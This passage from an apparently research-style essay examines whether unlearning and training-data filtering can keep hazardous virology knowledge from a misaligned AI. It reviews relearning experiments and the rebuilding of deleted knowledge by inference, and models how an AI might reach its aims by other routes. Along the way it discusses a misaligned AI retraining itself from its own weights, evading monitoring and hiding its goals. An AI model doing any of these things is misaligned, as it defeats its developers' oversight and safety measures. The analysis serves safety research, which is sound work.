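Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different approach in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They tested a public 7-billion-parameter model that the inventors of RMU had edited to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On the biology questions in WMDP, the original model scored 64.4 per cent and the edited one 29.9 per cent, not far above guessing. After fine-tuning on ten examples of general biology, none of which contained the deleted material, the edited model scored 61.6 per cent.

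They also recovered the full original score by altering the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing any weights. That method can't add knowledge, so the edited weights must still have contained the knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same original model to refuse questions on these topics. Its score fell to 27.9 per cent, then rose to 57.0 after the same ten examples. The unlearned model regained slightly more than the model trained to refuse.

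So RMU is closer to a patch than to a deletion. It leaves the dangerous strategies in the system's strategy space but makes the system bad at using them under ordinary conditions. A developer who used RMU to keep a misaligned AI ignorant of virology would be relying on the AI never overcoming that impairment.

Later work helps to explain both of these 2024 results. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what ought to be the best possible version of unlearning by retraining. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never been trained on it. A few steps of fine-tuning still reversed the change. Two models can apparently give much the same answers while only one of them has the facts stored, so matching the answers of a model that lacks the knowledge does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

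The same group found that imitation does work when the imitator starts from random weights. They unlearned the knowledge in one model and then trained a fresh one to copy its outputs, which is called distillation. The copy learned the abilities they wanted to keep but not the unwanted ones. In the toy model, a student that sees only the products $g k_i$, all close to zero, cannot learn the separate values of $k_i$. Lee and colleagues also propose a variant, UNDO, in which the student is a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly scrambled, so it has less to relearn. Developers already use distillation widely, so they could add the unlearning step to work they already do. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lee and colleagues used only small models, of at most 500 million parameters, and at most 500 steps of fine-tuning to bring the knowledge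 back.

### A model that never learned it

Like the fresh student, a filtered model never had the knowledge, so none is hidden in it. *Deep Ignorance* reports the large filtering experiment that O'Brien summarized in his online post. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model had the full data, and others had data without documents related to biological threats. The stronger of two filters removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main part of the training data.

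They measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, which cover relatively harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, not instructions for making them. These questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The team therefore made two harder versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the other, called the cloze version, they compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options side by side.

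The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze questions. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking. That method is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen topic, much as RMU does. The filtered models showed no clear overall loss of knowledge outside biology, although *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper by EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the training, mentions slight losses in general exam scores under the stronger filter.

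Filtering and circuit breaking differed most clearly when the team trained the models further. The team first used ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models soon regained their lost scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The team then fine-tuned all the models on the scientific papers that come with WMDP, the same kind of text that its questions were drawn from. The circuit-broken model reached the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. O'Brien reported that the filtered models also improved but had still not caught up after 10,000 steps (300 million tokens). Earlier methods had usually failed within several hundred steps.

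One attack did surprisingly well against the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues optimized a disturbance to the models' internal activity to make them answer correctly, and scores rose on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze questions. They suspect that the disturbance taught the models to guess better among the options. That would fit with the facts being absent, but the result also shows how much these conclusions depend on the question format.

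The team also tried teaching the models false biology on top of filtering. They had another model rewrite the WMDP papers with subtle or blatant errors, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. The models then seemed slightly slower to relearn the real material, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues think that text resembling biology may have been enough to help the models exploit shortcuts in the exam, and that documents written one by one did not form a coherent false account. This is a second setback for Roger's hope that convincing falsehoods could stop a model from regaining missing knowledge.

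Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They made 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered model did little better than guess without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because the unfiltered model also had background knowledge in its weights.

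With circuit breaking added, filtered models mostly failed the questions even when the answer was in the prompt. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and gave them the abstract.

### What relearning costs

The fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so the computing power required would deter hardly anyone. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many and that an attacker who can run 100 could easily run thousands more. They expect data to be the real obstacle. The WMDP benchmark and its documents cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this relatively harmless substitute. It is still unclear how good such a collection would have to be. EleutherAI calls the result tamper-resistance and doesn't expect the models to withstand unlimited training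 on good data.

The experiment's 300 million tokens were only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The filter had removed far more text than that, although much of it was probably harmless. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of relevant text doesn't undo filtering, but not how much would, since the team stopped before the filtered models caught up.

Does relearning become harder or easier as models grow? Rathi and Radford found that their word-level filtering became more effective with scale and withstood deliberate fine-tuning. They also found that it preserved more useful knowledge than filtering whole documents, for the same effect. This is the most encouraging recent evidence for developers, since a method that worked only on small models would be of little use. However, their models were small, and "more effective" means compared with unfiltered models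 of the same size. A large filtered model could fall far behind an unfiltered one and still learn quickly from a good textbook.

There are also reasons to expect trouble with larger models. Roger warns that a big model might guess forbidden facts from the data a filter lets through, and that developers have to get the filter right on the first try because experiments on smaller models are not perfectly informative. O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of their paper, still call for studies of larger and more capable filtered models. The experiment with the programming language Rust also suggests that general ability can make relearning easier in some subjects. Results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold for a frontier system.

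### Training as a second optimizer

An attacker may fine-tune a model to get deleted knowledge back, but training can also restore it when nobody wants that. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is itself an optimizer, separate from any search the model carries out. It repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. If the deleted knowledge would make a training task easier, weights that contain it do better on the task, so training tends to move towards them. This can happen without the model having a goal or noticing that anything is missing.

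How easily training can do this depends again on whether the knowledge is hidden or gone. In the toy model, the benefit of opening the gate a little is

$$\frac{\partial (g k_i)}{\partial g} = k_i.$$

If the facts are intact, opening the gate brings an immediate improvement, so training will open it. This is the weight-space counterpart of an AI switching to the nearest strategy that a patch doesn't cover. If every $k_i$ is zero, opening the gate doesn't help, and training has to rebuild the knowledge from its data.

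How easily a model relearns deleted knowledge also depends on the form of the training data. A model that trains on biology papers can learn the facts directly from the text. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each attempt, so it has to produce the right answer before training can reinforce it. It will guess a single question with four options correctly a quarter of the time, but a procedure with 20 steps, each with four options and no partial credit, would succeed by luck about once in a trillion attempts. Partial credit would make the search much easier. A model whose knowledge was only suppressed is easier to retrain this way, because it may still produce the right answer now and then, and each success makes that answer more likely.

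Training on tasks that don't need the deleted knowledge doesn't reward a model for relearning it. In the Wikipedia experiment, filtered models didn't regain the knowledge, but the same training restored it in circuit-broken models. Ten examples of general biology were enough to restore it in the models that Łucki and colleagues studied. Neither kind of data rewarded the models for knowing the suppressed facts. Presumably the adjustments that kept those facts hidden were delicate, and unrelated changes to the weights disturbed them. Unrelated training is therefore much less likely to fill a gap in a model's knowledge than to restore knowledge that was only suppressed.

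All of these experiments used fine-tuning on text or exam questions. None gave a filtered model a long course of reinforcement learning on useful scientific work, which is closer to what developers would do, and then checked what it had learned about the removed subject. The nearest recent evidence concerns bad behaviour. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on exam questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then suppressed the cheating by several methods and trained the models further, either on the original cheating data or on 6,000 unrelated examples of reasoning.

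In a model of 20 billion parameters, the hint initially led the model to get wrong 70.3 per cent of the answers it would otherwise have got right. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 5.9 per cent, but He and colleagues found that this often left bad behaviour easy to reactivate. Their method, which trains the model to recover from answers that have already started to go wrong, cut the rate to 2.0 per cent, and its effect lasted longer in most of their comparisons. In a smaller model, however, ordinary fine-tuning was more resistant to a large amount of further training on the cheating data.

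So later training can undo an earlier correction without anyone intending it. The figures are weak evidence about deleted knowledge, though, because a tendency to cheat requires no particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction in trying to explain why filtering works for biology but seems to work much less well for toxic language. They suspect that a model can be toxic without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents and are lost when those documents are removed.

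### When the model does the recovering

A misaligned model could in principle recover its virology knowledge by using the attacker's method to retrain itself. It would need access to its own weights, suitable data and a couple of processors for a day or so. The processors would be the easiest to get. The weights are normally behind the developer's security controls, and an AI that copied or modified them would already have got past a good deal of supervision. This might be easier for an AI that helps run its developer's training experiments, since starting a training run would look like part of its job.

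A model might not need retraining to recover suppressed knowledge. Łucki and colleagues found that placing certain text before a question restored much of the edited model's accuracy without changing its weights. They found the text with an automated search that used the model's internals, which a deployed model normally can't inspect. We don't know from their work whether a capable model could find such text by trying different prompts on itself, but the possibility is another reason not to count suppression as removal.

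For most models, reading would be much simpler. The open-book experiment suggests that a filtered model with a search engine can often use a passage it couldn't have written. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a malicious person can find the passage with a search tool, the model adds little, because the person could have read it directly. This argument doesn't apply when the model itself is misaligned, because the search tool gives it the knowledge that the filter removed.

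But the experiment was an easy case. The researchers chose the right abstract and put it in the prompt, so the model only had to pick out the answer. A model working alone would have to work out what to search for, identify reliable sources and combine many of them, possibly without the background needed to understand a technical paper. It would also leave a record of its searches. Roger accepts that removing information from the weights can't stop a model from relearning it in context, and would use monitoring or other measures for that. The developer of a closed research system could also keep the dangerous papers out of the model's reach, but this wouldn't be feasible for an assistant with access to the whole Internet.

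The combination of filtering and circuit breaking may be more useful against a misaligned model than against an attacker. It failed when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text, and a model without access to its own weights can read the text but can't fine-tune itself. But circuit breaking also wore off under ordinary training on Wikipedia, so the developer's next round of training might remove it by accident. Anyone relying on the combination would have to reapply circuit breaking after each round and repeat the open-book test to see whether the combination still worked.

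## Working out the deleted knowledge from what remains

Even if an AI had no trace of the deleted knowledge in its weights and no document to read it in, it might work out the missing part from everything else it knows, by reasoning or experiment. This is the strongest reason to apply the argument about patches to deletion as well. An AI with virology deleted would still be able to solve problems, because developers can't remove that ability without losing most of what makes the AI worth having.

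### One set of abilities for both jobs

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, makes the general argument in *Deep Deceptiveness*. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think they could make an AI honest by training it against deception. He supposes that this training gives the AI internal mechanisms that detect the beginnings of a deceptive thought and stop it. He objects that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving the operators would advance the AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and the developers have built a general system for finding and using such facts.

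A capable AI learns general ways of thinking, such as simplifying a problem, restating it or investigating why an earlier attempt stalled. None of these is deceptive, and each is useful on many harmless tasks. But the AI can combine them in a new way and gain the benefits of deception without any thought that the mechanisms against deception detect. Developers could try to train it not to make new combinations, but Soares thinks this would cripple it, whereas training against openly deceptive thoughts barely affects its ordinary work.

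Early success is therefore poor evidence of later success, as it was with patches. An AI may seem easy to make honest early in training because it has not yet learned the general methods. Gradual training also doesn't guarantee a gradual warning, because the AI can develop a method in small steps on harmless problems and first apply it to a forbidden one when the method is already powerful.

Soares illustrates this with an invented story that he calls fanciful and unlikely. He claims only that any set of mental tools good enough for hard problems will have some weakness of this sort. Mark Xu of ARC, an alignment research group, read a draft and asked why the nearest strategy left open by the AI's trained aversions would be so elaborate, rather than something far more mundane. Soares thought the question was fair. It weakens the story more than the argument, because an easier way around the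 restriction would make the restriction even weaker.

Soares sees two possible remedies. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not actually serve, or they could make sure that it never combines its ways of thinking in a way that lets it notice deception is useful. He thinks the second would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than people expect. Deleting knowledge is closer to the second, because it makes useful facts harder to reach without changing the AI's goals or making any virus less dangerous.

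A commenter on O'Brien's post about filtering applied the argument to missing knowledge. A model that has never read about a weapon might still design one by reasoning from general physics and chemistry, if somebody described the effect they wanted. The commenter said developers could prevent this only by removing those sciences altogether or by damaging the model's ability to solve problems. The commenter cited *Deep Deceptiveness* for the point that a model would reconstruct harmful knowledge with the same circuits that make it useful elsewhere.

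The commenter was less sure that language models would ever reconstruct the deleted knowledge. Reconstruction resembles innovation, and in 2025 the commenter thought the models had been "pretty bad at this so far". But it might require less innovation than it seems, because the remaining data contain so many "shadows" of what the filter removed.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make a similar claim about unlearning. A model that has unlearned how to synthesize certain chemicals may rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge it retains, and one that has unlearned security exploits may reconstruct them from basic programming concepts. They argue that this can happen because a fact can be fairly localized in a model, whereas a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, possibly from different fields. Developers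 who remove some of the pieces can't be sure that the rest won't combine to restore the capability.

Barez and colleagues call a model's ability to rebuild a deleted capability from its remaining knowledge an inherent limitation of unlearning, but they cite no experiment in which a model did so. The experiments they cite on the return of unlearned abilities mostly concern fine-tuning and adversarial attacks, which recover knowledge the model still has or teach it again. They recommend testing whether models can rebuild what they have lost. Until somebody runs such tests on dangerous subjects, their claim is a plausible hypothesis.

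### What reasoning can't supply

The AI in *Deep Deceptiveness* has all the knowledge it needs. Training has made some thoughts hard for it to think, but it can still use that knowledge by approaching the subject from another direction. A filtered model has no such difficulty thinking about viruses, but it may lack the facts to reason from.

Suppose a model has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If it knows what a prime is and can do arithmetic, it has all it needs to find one, because the theorem follows from those premises. It can't deduce the founding year of the World Health Organization, because everything else it knows may be equally compatible with 1948 and 1949. Philosophers call such a fact contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise. To learn it, the model needs an observation or somebody's record of one.

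Most practical science is a mixture. Take again a procedure with 20 steps and four options at each. If general chemistry settles 15 of the steps, the number of combinations falls from about a trillion to

$$4^5 = 1024.$$

Reasoning has ruled out nearly all the possibilities, but a model that had to guess the five remaining steps, with four options each, would still be right only about once in a thousand attempts. If it could test each step separately, it would need at most 15 tests, because once three options fail at a step, the fourth must be right. The difficulty of re-derivation therefore depends on how much the AI can work out from the knowledge it retains and whether it can test the rest.

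Fabien Roger makes a similar distinction in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. He thinks some information is very hard to rediscover, even for an AI that is very good at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. His examples are biology, especially virology, and most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it and that company's place in world politics. He also lists information that an AI could probably work out with enough time to think: the known classes of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and ways for a misaligned AI to gain power. He would still remove this information from current AIs, provided somebody monitors their written reasoning.

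This fits the distinction between theorems and contingent facts fairly well. A class of software vulnerability follows from how computers handle memory and input, so a model that can program has most of the premises. A misaligned AI's reasons to hide its goals follow from a short description of how developers train and correct it. Persuasion is less like a theorem, but ordinary human writing contains many attempts at it, and these would remain in the training data after textbooks on persuasion were filtered out.

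The facts about a virus depend on its evolutionary history and on chemistry too complicated to calculate from first principles. In theory a good enough simulation could replace some experiments, but it would have to start from accurate data about the virus. Better reasoning would make virology somewhat easier to re-derive, because a clever AI can choose its experiments well and learn more from each one, but it would still need some experiments.

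Roger's other example of information that is hard to rediscover, the names of a company's managers, seems weaker. An AI can't deduce these names from general knowledge, but one that works inside the company may read them in emails, documents and code comments. Facts about a model's situation are hard to work out only if the model sees very little of that situation. Deleted knowledge of virology is less likely to be recovered this way, since few jobs outside biology would show an AI how a virus behaves.

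Another commenter under O'Brien's post argued that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, because anyone who knows plenty of chemistry or biology should easily arrive at the idea of explosives or bioweapons. The commenter is probably right about the idea. An AI with no concept of bioweapons might well reinvent it from what it knew about infection and war, but it still wouldn't know how to make a bioweapon, which is the knowledge developers most need to remove.

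Roger accepts that deletion can't stop an AI from rediscovering forbidden information. He expects AIs to be able to rediscover more as they become more powerful, and he doesn't think deletion would protect anyone from a radically superintelligent one. In the model with made-up numbers, this means that $r$, the effort needed to regain the knowledge, falls as AIs improve. It could fall almost to zero for a subject that follows from general principles, but for a subject full of contingent facts it can't fall below the effort needed to make the observations or find someone else's.

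### Facts that follow from other facts

The clearest measurements of deducible knowledge come from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which uses a deliberately simple dataset about 100 invented people. It has 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. One fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that loses only this fact can still deduce it if it retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

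They therefore define a stricter standard. Write $K$ for all the facts that the model knew, $D$ for those it has lost and $R$ for a set of rules of inference, which in the experiment were 48 rules about families. Let $\Omega(K \setminus D, R)$ stand for everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $f$ when

$$f \notin \Omega(K \setminus D,\; R).$$

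Developers want to lose as little other knowledge as possible. A minimal set is a group of facts whose removal makes $f$ impossible to deduce, but restoring any one of them would make $f$ deducible again. A fact can have several minimal sets. In the example, removing the target along with either Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father is enough. For more than half of the facts in the dataset, a search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

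Wu and colleagues taught the facts to four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and then used four methods to try to unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. For each attempt, they took the minimal set that the method had come closest to removing, and measured how much of it was gone and how many of the other facts remained. No combination of method and model averaged at least 80 per cent on both measures. When the methods removed at least 80 per cent of a minimal set, the best combination kept 77 per cent of the other facts on average, which is a large loss for unlearning one relationship. Even 80 per cent removal fails the strict standard, because the target can still be deduced unless at least one minimal set is removed completely.

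Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen material, could remove the target alone with little other damage. Removing the connected facts as well was much harder, since a single target could require the removal of more than ten. The damage was mostly to similar knowledge. When gradient ascent removed at least 80 per cent of a minimal set from the two largest models, they kept over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships. In virology, the similar knowledge would include much of medicine.

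The more effective methods worked better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, so removing one fact tends to remove related ones too. If so, the connections that help a model deduce a deleted fact may also help developers delete the facts it could be deduced from. But all four models were small by current standards, and even the best of them scored below the target.

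This experiment measured whether the target followed from the remaining facts, but did not have the models deduce it. A capable model should manage a two-step inference about a family, but deductions about real subjects take longer and less certain chains of inference. A later study, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), tries to allow for that uncertainty. It queries an unlearned model for related facts that might support the target, taking into account that the model may retain some of them only partly. A more powerful model then acts as an adversary and judges whether the target can still be inferred from those facts.

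*Making LLMs Truly Forget* reports that common tests of unlearning overlook such inferences. It also explains why deleting a fact is harder than correcting one. A correction requires updating the fact's consequences, while a deletion requires tracing everything that might support the fact and deciding which supports to cut.

Wu and colleagues had a complete list of rules for family relationships, so they could calculate which facts to remove. Nobody has such a list for virology. A developer who tried to cut every possible line of reasoning to a dangerous procedure might have to remove a large part of cell biology and chemistry, which is the dilemma the commenter described. But the dilemma arises only if the remaining science implies the procedure. If the procedure depends on contingent facts that the model cannot observe, developers can remove those facts and leave the general science alone.

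### Facts that no document states

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave hints about it in thousands of others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints during training. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model must infer something from many training examples and then use it without any of them in its prompt.

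In the best-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five hidden ones, each a major city identified only by a label, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not pick a near neighbour, and added some noise to the distances. No example named the hidden city or mentioned its country. After about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the model could name it 56 per cent of the time. When they asked what people commonly ate there and offered foods from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, the model gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent.

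Other tasks involved less familiar facts. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions could often write down a simple function, such as one that added 883 to its input, but struggled with more complex ones. In a task with biased coins, the models trained only on the results of individual flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time with 90 per cent confidence requires at least 122 flips. From the probabilities a model gave, the researchers could tell which bias it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. The models had therefore combined evidence from many examples, none of which was enough by itself.

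The models did this without writing any reasoning down. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, again without letting it reason in writing. This suggests that the inference took place during training rather than at the time of the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that mattered for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. Both models are now several generations old, so that assessment no longer offers much reassurance.

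The experiment's tasks were also easier than inferring deleted virology. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to discover that "City 50337" was Paris. The functions and coins were new to the models, but a line of code or a single number could describe each one. The researchers had also designed every dataset so that its examples together revealed the answer. A filtered model's training data contain many irrelevant documents and may not determine the missing fact at all. However, Treutlein and colleagues note that the greater variety of ordinary training data might help a model make such inferences.

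Filtered models provide a more direct test, since they still train on billions of words full of incidental references to medicine and disease. If those references were enough, the models should have filled in some of the missing knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on the hardest questions about biological threats, and Rathi and Radford's fell further behind unfiltered models as computing power increased a hundredfold. At least in that range, scale helped models learn from medical text more than it helped them make up for its absence.

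A wide filter probably helps here because it removes many of the hints along with the facts. But these models were small, and the exam questions tested recall rather than what the models could work out in a long investigation. The results are good evidence that ordinary training doesn't automatically fill a large gap in a small model, but much weaker evidence that a large model couldn't fill one deliberately.

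### From new proofs to new biology

The commenter's doubt about innovation now looks mistaken in mathematics. By autumn 2026, language models were proving new theorems, so they can derive some things that were not in any document they were trained on. This removes the most general reason to think deleted knowledge will stay deleted.

A model's ability to work out deleted mathematics is weaker evidence that it could do the same in biology. A model can check each step of a proof as it goes, without outside information, and a computer can check the whole proof if it is in a formal language. An argument in biology can be logically valid and still fail because one of its premises is false, and rereading the argument won't reveal which one.

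Checking matters a great deal when a task depends on many inferences. Suppose that an AI needs ten facts and infers each correctly 56 per cent of the time, borrowing the figure for hidden cities. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability

$$0.56^{10} \approx 0.003.$$

Such odds would be tolerable in mathematics. An AI that made 1,000 independent attempts and could recognize a correct one would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Without a way to check, the AI could not tell which of the 1,000 candidates, if any, was right. It could test them in a laboratory, but each test would take time, materials and equipment.

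The models that prove new theorems were trained on a great deal of published mathematics, so they extend a subject their training covered, whereas a filtered model would have to rebuild one that was left out. A fairer comparison would remove a whole branch of mathematics from the training data and test whether the model could reconstruct it. Success would show that the model could re-derive a missing subject, but only one in which conclusions follow from premises.

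Software falls between mathematics and biology in how easily an AI could work out deleted knowledge. General principles don't settle whether a particular program has a flaw, but an AI that has the program can read it, run it and see what happens within seconds. This supports Roger's view that deleted knowledge of software vulnerabilities is easier to rediscover than virology. Progress in mathematics and programming could therefore make some deletions ineffective while others still worked.

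In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and worried that his earlier work had been too optimistic. His immediate concern was people who download a model's weights and fine-tune it or give it the missing documents. He also thinks he relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025 when he argued that a model adds little to a search tool. By autumn 2026 he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, running his experiments around the clock.

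His experiments involve training AI models, so Claude can run them on a computer. To run biology experiments, an AI needs laboratory equipment or human help, which its own developers may provide. If they filter virology out of a model and then use the model to plan experiments on cells and interpret the results, that work will give it observations relevant to virology. Those observations may not cover the most dangerous facts, but the model would no longer have to rely on reasoning alone, which is what made virology so hard to re-derive.

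## Reaching the same end by another route

Suppose a deletion succeeds completely, so that the AI has no trace of virology in its weights, can't read about it and can't work it out. The AI can still look for a route (a way to its end and the knowledge this requires) that doesn't involve virology. Switching to such a route is called route substitution, and it is the closest parallel to Yudkowsky's original argument. The AI leaves the restriction in place and goes around it, as the happiness AI did when it switched from heroin to cocaine.

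### Fixed plans and open-ended aims

The effect of deleting a capability depends on how specific the end is. Someone set on making one particular virus can't get useful help from a model that lacks virology knowledge, however much knowledge it has of computers or persuasion. They have to find the virology knowledge elsewhere or give up.

A misaligned AI might have a much broader goal, such as freedom from its developers' control. A virus would be only one of several means to that goal, and the AI might find another using the rest of what it knows. Deleting its knowledge of virology would then hinder it only to the extent that its next-best option is worse than using a virus.

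This difference comes from their ends, not from one of them being human. A person who wants to do as much damage as possible by any means may also switch methods, and an AI that somehow cared only about making a virus would not. But researchers who worry about misaligned AI mostly worry about broad ends, because power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of his own book chapter, Sotala (2018) points out that an AI that turns against its creators might not be trying to take over the world. It might only want to act more autonomously and be able to defeat takeover attempts by more powerful AIs. More routes will lead to this modest end than to world domination, so deleting the knowledge behind any one of them does less to prevent it.

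### Would it switch?

Barez and colleagues suggest that removing a model's knowledge of one chemical synthesis could lead it to make harmful substances from other materials by a different pathway. They add that after a model unlearns knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the new pathways may be harder to detect. Their wording at one point implies that somebody has observed this, but they describe no experiment that shows it, so it remains a conjecture.

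A model could plausibly reach the same end by another route. If it already knew two pathways and had lost only the better one, it wouldn't have to invent anything. The second might be harder to detect because the people who designed the monitoring had the first in mind. Researchers could test the idea harmlessly by making a model unlearn the usual way of producing some dye, then asking it how to make the dye and checking whether it offers another method.

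There is more evidence about people. Yudkowsky remarks on Arbital about firms that evade the spirit of a law. Their behavior resembles what criminologists call displacement. When the authorities make one crime harder, offenders may commit another crime instead, or the same crime in another way.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it occurs. They found displacement in 26 per cent of more than 570 separate checks, and the opposite, a fall in crime that the project had not targeted, in 27 per cent. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

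The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type. Nearly half of the checks were for crime moving to another place, which has little to do with route substitution. The closest types are switching to a different offence, which appeared in 36 of 140 checks, and switching to a different tactic, which appeared in 11 of 49. Because these are shares of checks, they don't show how likely a given offender was to switch. The Center warns that they may be too low, because offenders sometimes move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as Internet fraud.

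Even so, the reviews are evidence against the claim that people always find a substitute. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no sign of an increase in bank or other robberies. Many offenders take an easy opportunity and stop when it disappears. The Center thinks a casual shoplifter, for example, is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security.

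The same research supports Yudkowsky's claim that a blocked agent turns to the nearest alternative. Offenders who do switch tend to choose places, targets and tactics close to the ones they know, since unfamiliar crimes take more effort and carry more risk. Career criminals and people with an addiction are more likely to switch than casual offenders, and highly motivated offenders may learn new skills to do so.

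A misaligned AI would probably behave more like the career criminal. It is assumed to be committed to its goal, and a model trained on most of human writing has many skills that a burglar would need years to learn. The comparison with crime is also a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because the firms he had in mind switch to something legal, while an offender who switches to another crime still risks prison.

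Terrorists may be a better comparison than shoplifters, because many of them pursue a broad political aim by whatever means are available. The evidence on whether they switch methods or targets when security improves is mixed. Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that summarizes research on crime prevention, reports that airport security had no statistically significant effect on hijackings and other terrorism taken together. This is what one would expect if terrorists had switched methods, but the data may also have been too noisy to show an effect. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether stronger security inside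 the United States after September 2001 had pushed attacks towards American targets abroad, and found no support for this.

In 2026, AI agents found other routes to the network when one was blocked, but they had lost access while keeping all their knowledge.

### When routes share a requirement

Whether a determined AI has anywhere to switch to depends on what its routes have in common. Write $R_i$ for the knowledge that route $i$ requires, $s_i$ for its chance of success and $D$ for the knowledge that developers delete. If the AI can't get any of $D$ back, it can use only the routes that need none of it, and its best chance is

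$$\max_{i:\; R_i \cap D = \emptyset} s_i,$$

or zero if no route is left.

Suppose an AI has three routes to the same end. The first uses a virus and would succeed with probability 0.6, the second uses a bacterium (0.5), and the third breaks into computer systems (0.2). Only the first requires virology, the first two require general microbiology, and all three require knowing how the AI's developers monitor it.

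| Deleted knowledge | Routes lost | Best remaining chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.6 |
| Virology | First | 0.5 |
| Microbiology, including virology | First and second | 0.2 |
| How developers monitor the AI | All three | 0 |

A shared requirement is knowledge that many or all routes depend on. In this example, deleting virology hardly helps. The requirement shared by all three routes may be a much smaller body of knowledge, but deleting it leaves the AI with none of the three routes.

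Deletions can also be more useful together than separately. If developers delete only what the second route needs and the first doesn't, the AI's best chance stays at 0.6, because it would have taken the first route regardless. If they have already closed the first route, the same deletion lowers the AI's chance from 0.5 to 0.2. Developers who test deletions one at a time might therefore reject one that would help when combined with another.

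The numbers change if the AI can try every route. With independent outcomes, its chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.84.$$

Closing the first route lowers this to 0.6, a loss of 0.24 instead of 0.1. Closing the first two leaves 0.2, as before. Which calculation is more realistic depends mainly on whether the AI would get a second attempt after its developers noticed the first.

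The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the underlying logic. A conjunctive risk needs several conditions to hold at once, whereas any one of several conditions is enough for a disjunctive risk. Most real risks are a mixture. For example, a disaster might happen if $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both true, or if $C_3$ is, which in symbols is $(C_1 \land C_2) \lor C_3$. Preventing $C_1$ isn't enough there, because $C_3$ can still cause the disaster. But if two routes, $A$ and $B$, both require some knowledge $K$, then

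$$(K \land A) \lor (K \land B) = K \land (A \lor B).$$

Anyone who removes $K$ has closed both routes, and would have closed a hundred if they all required it.

### Cutting every path

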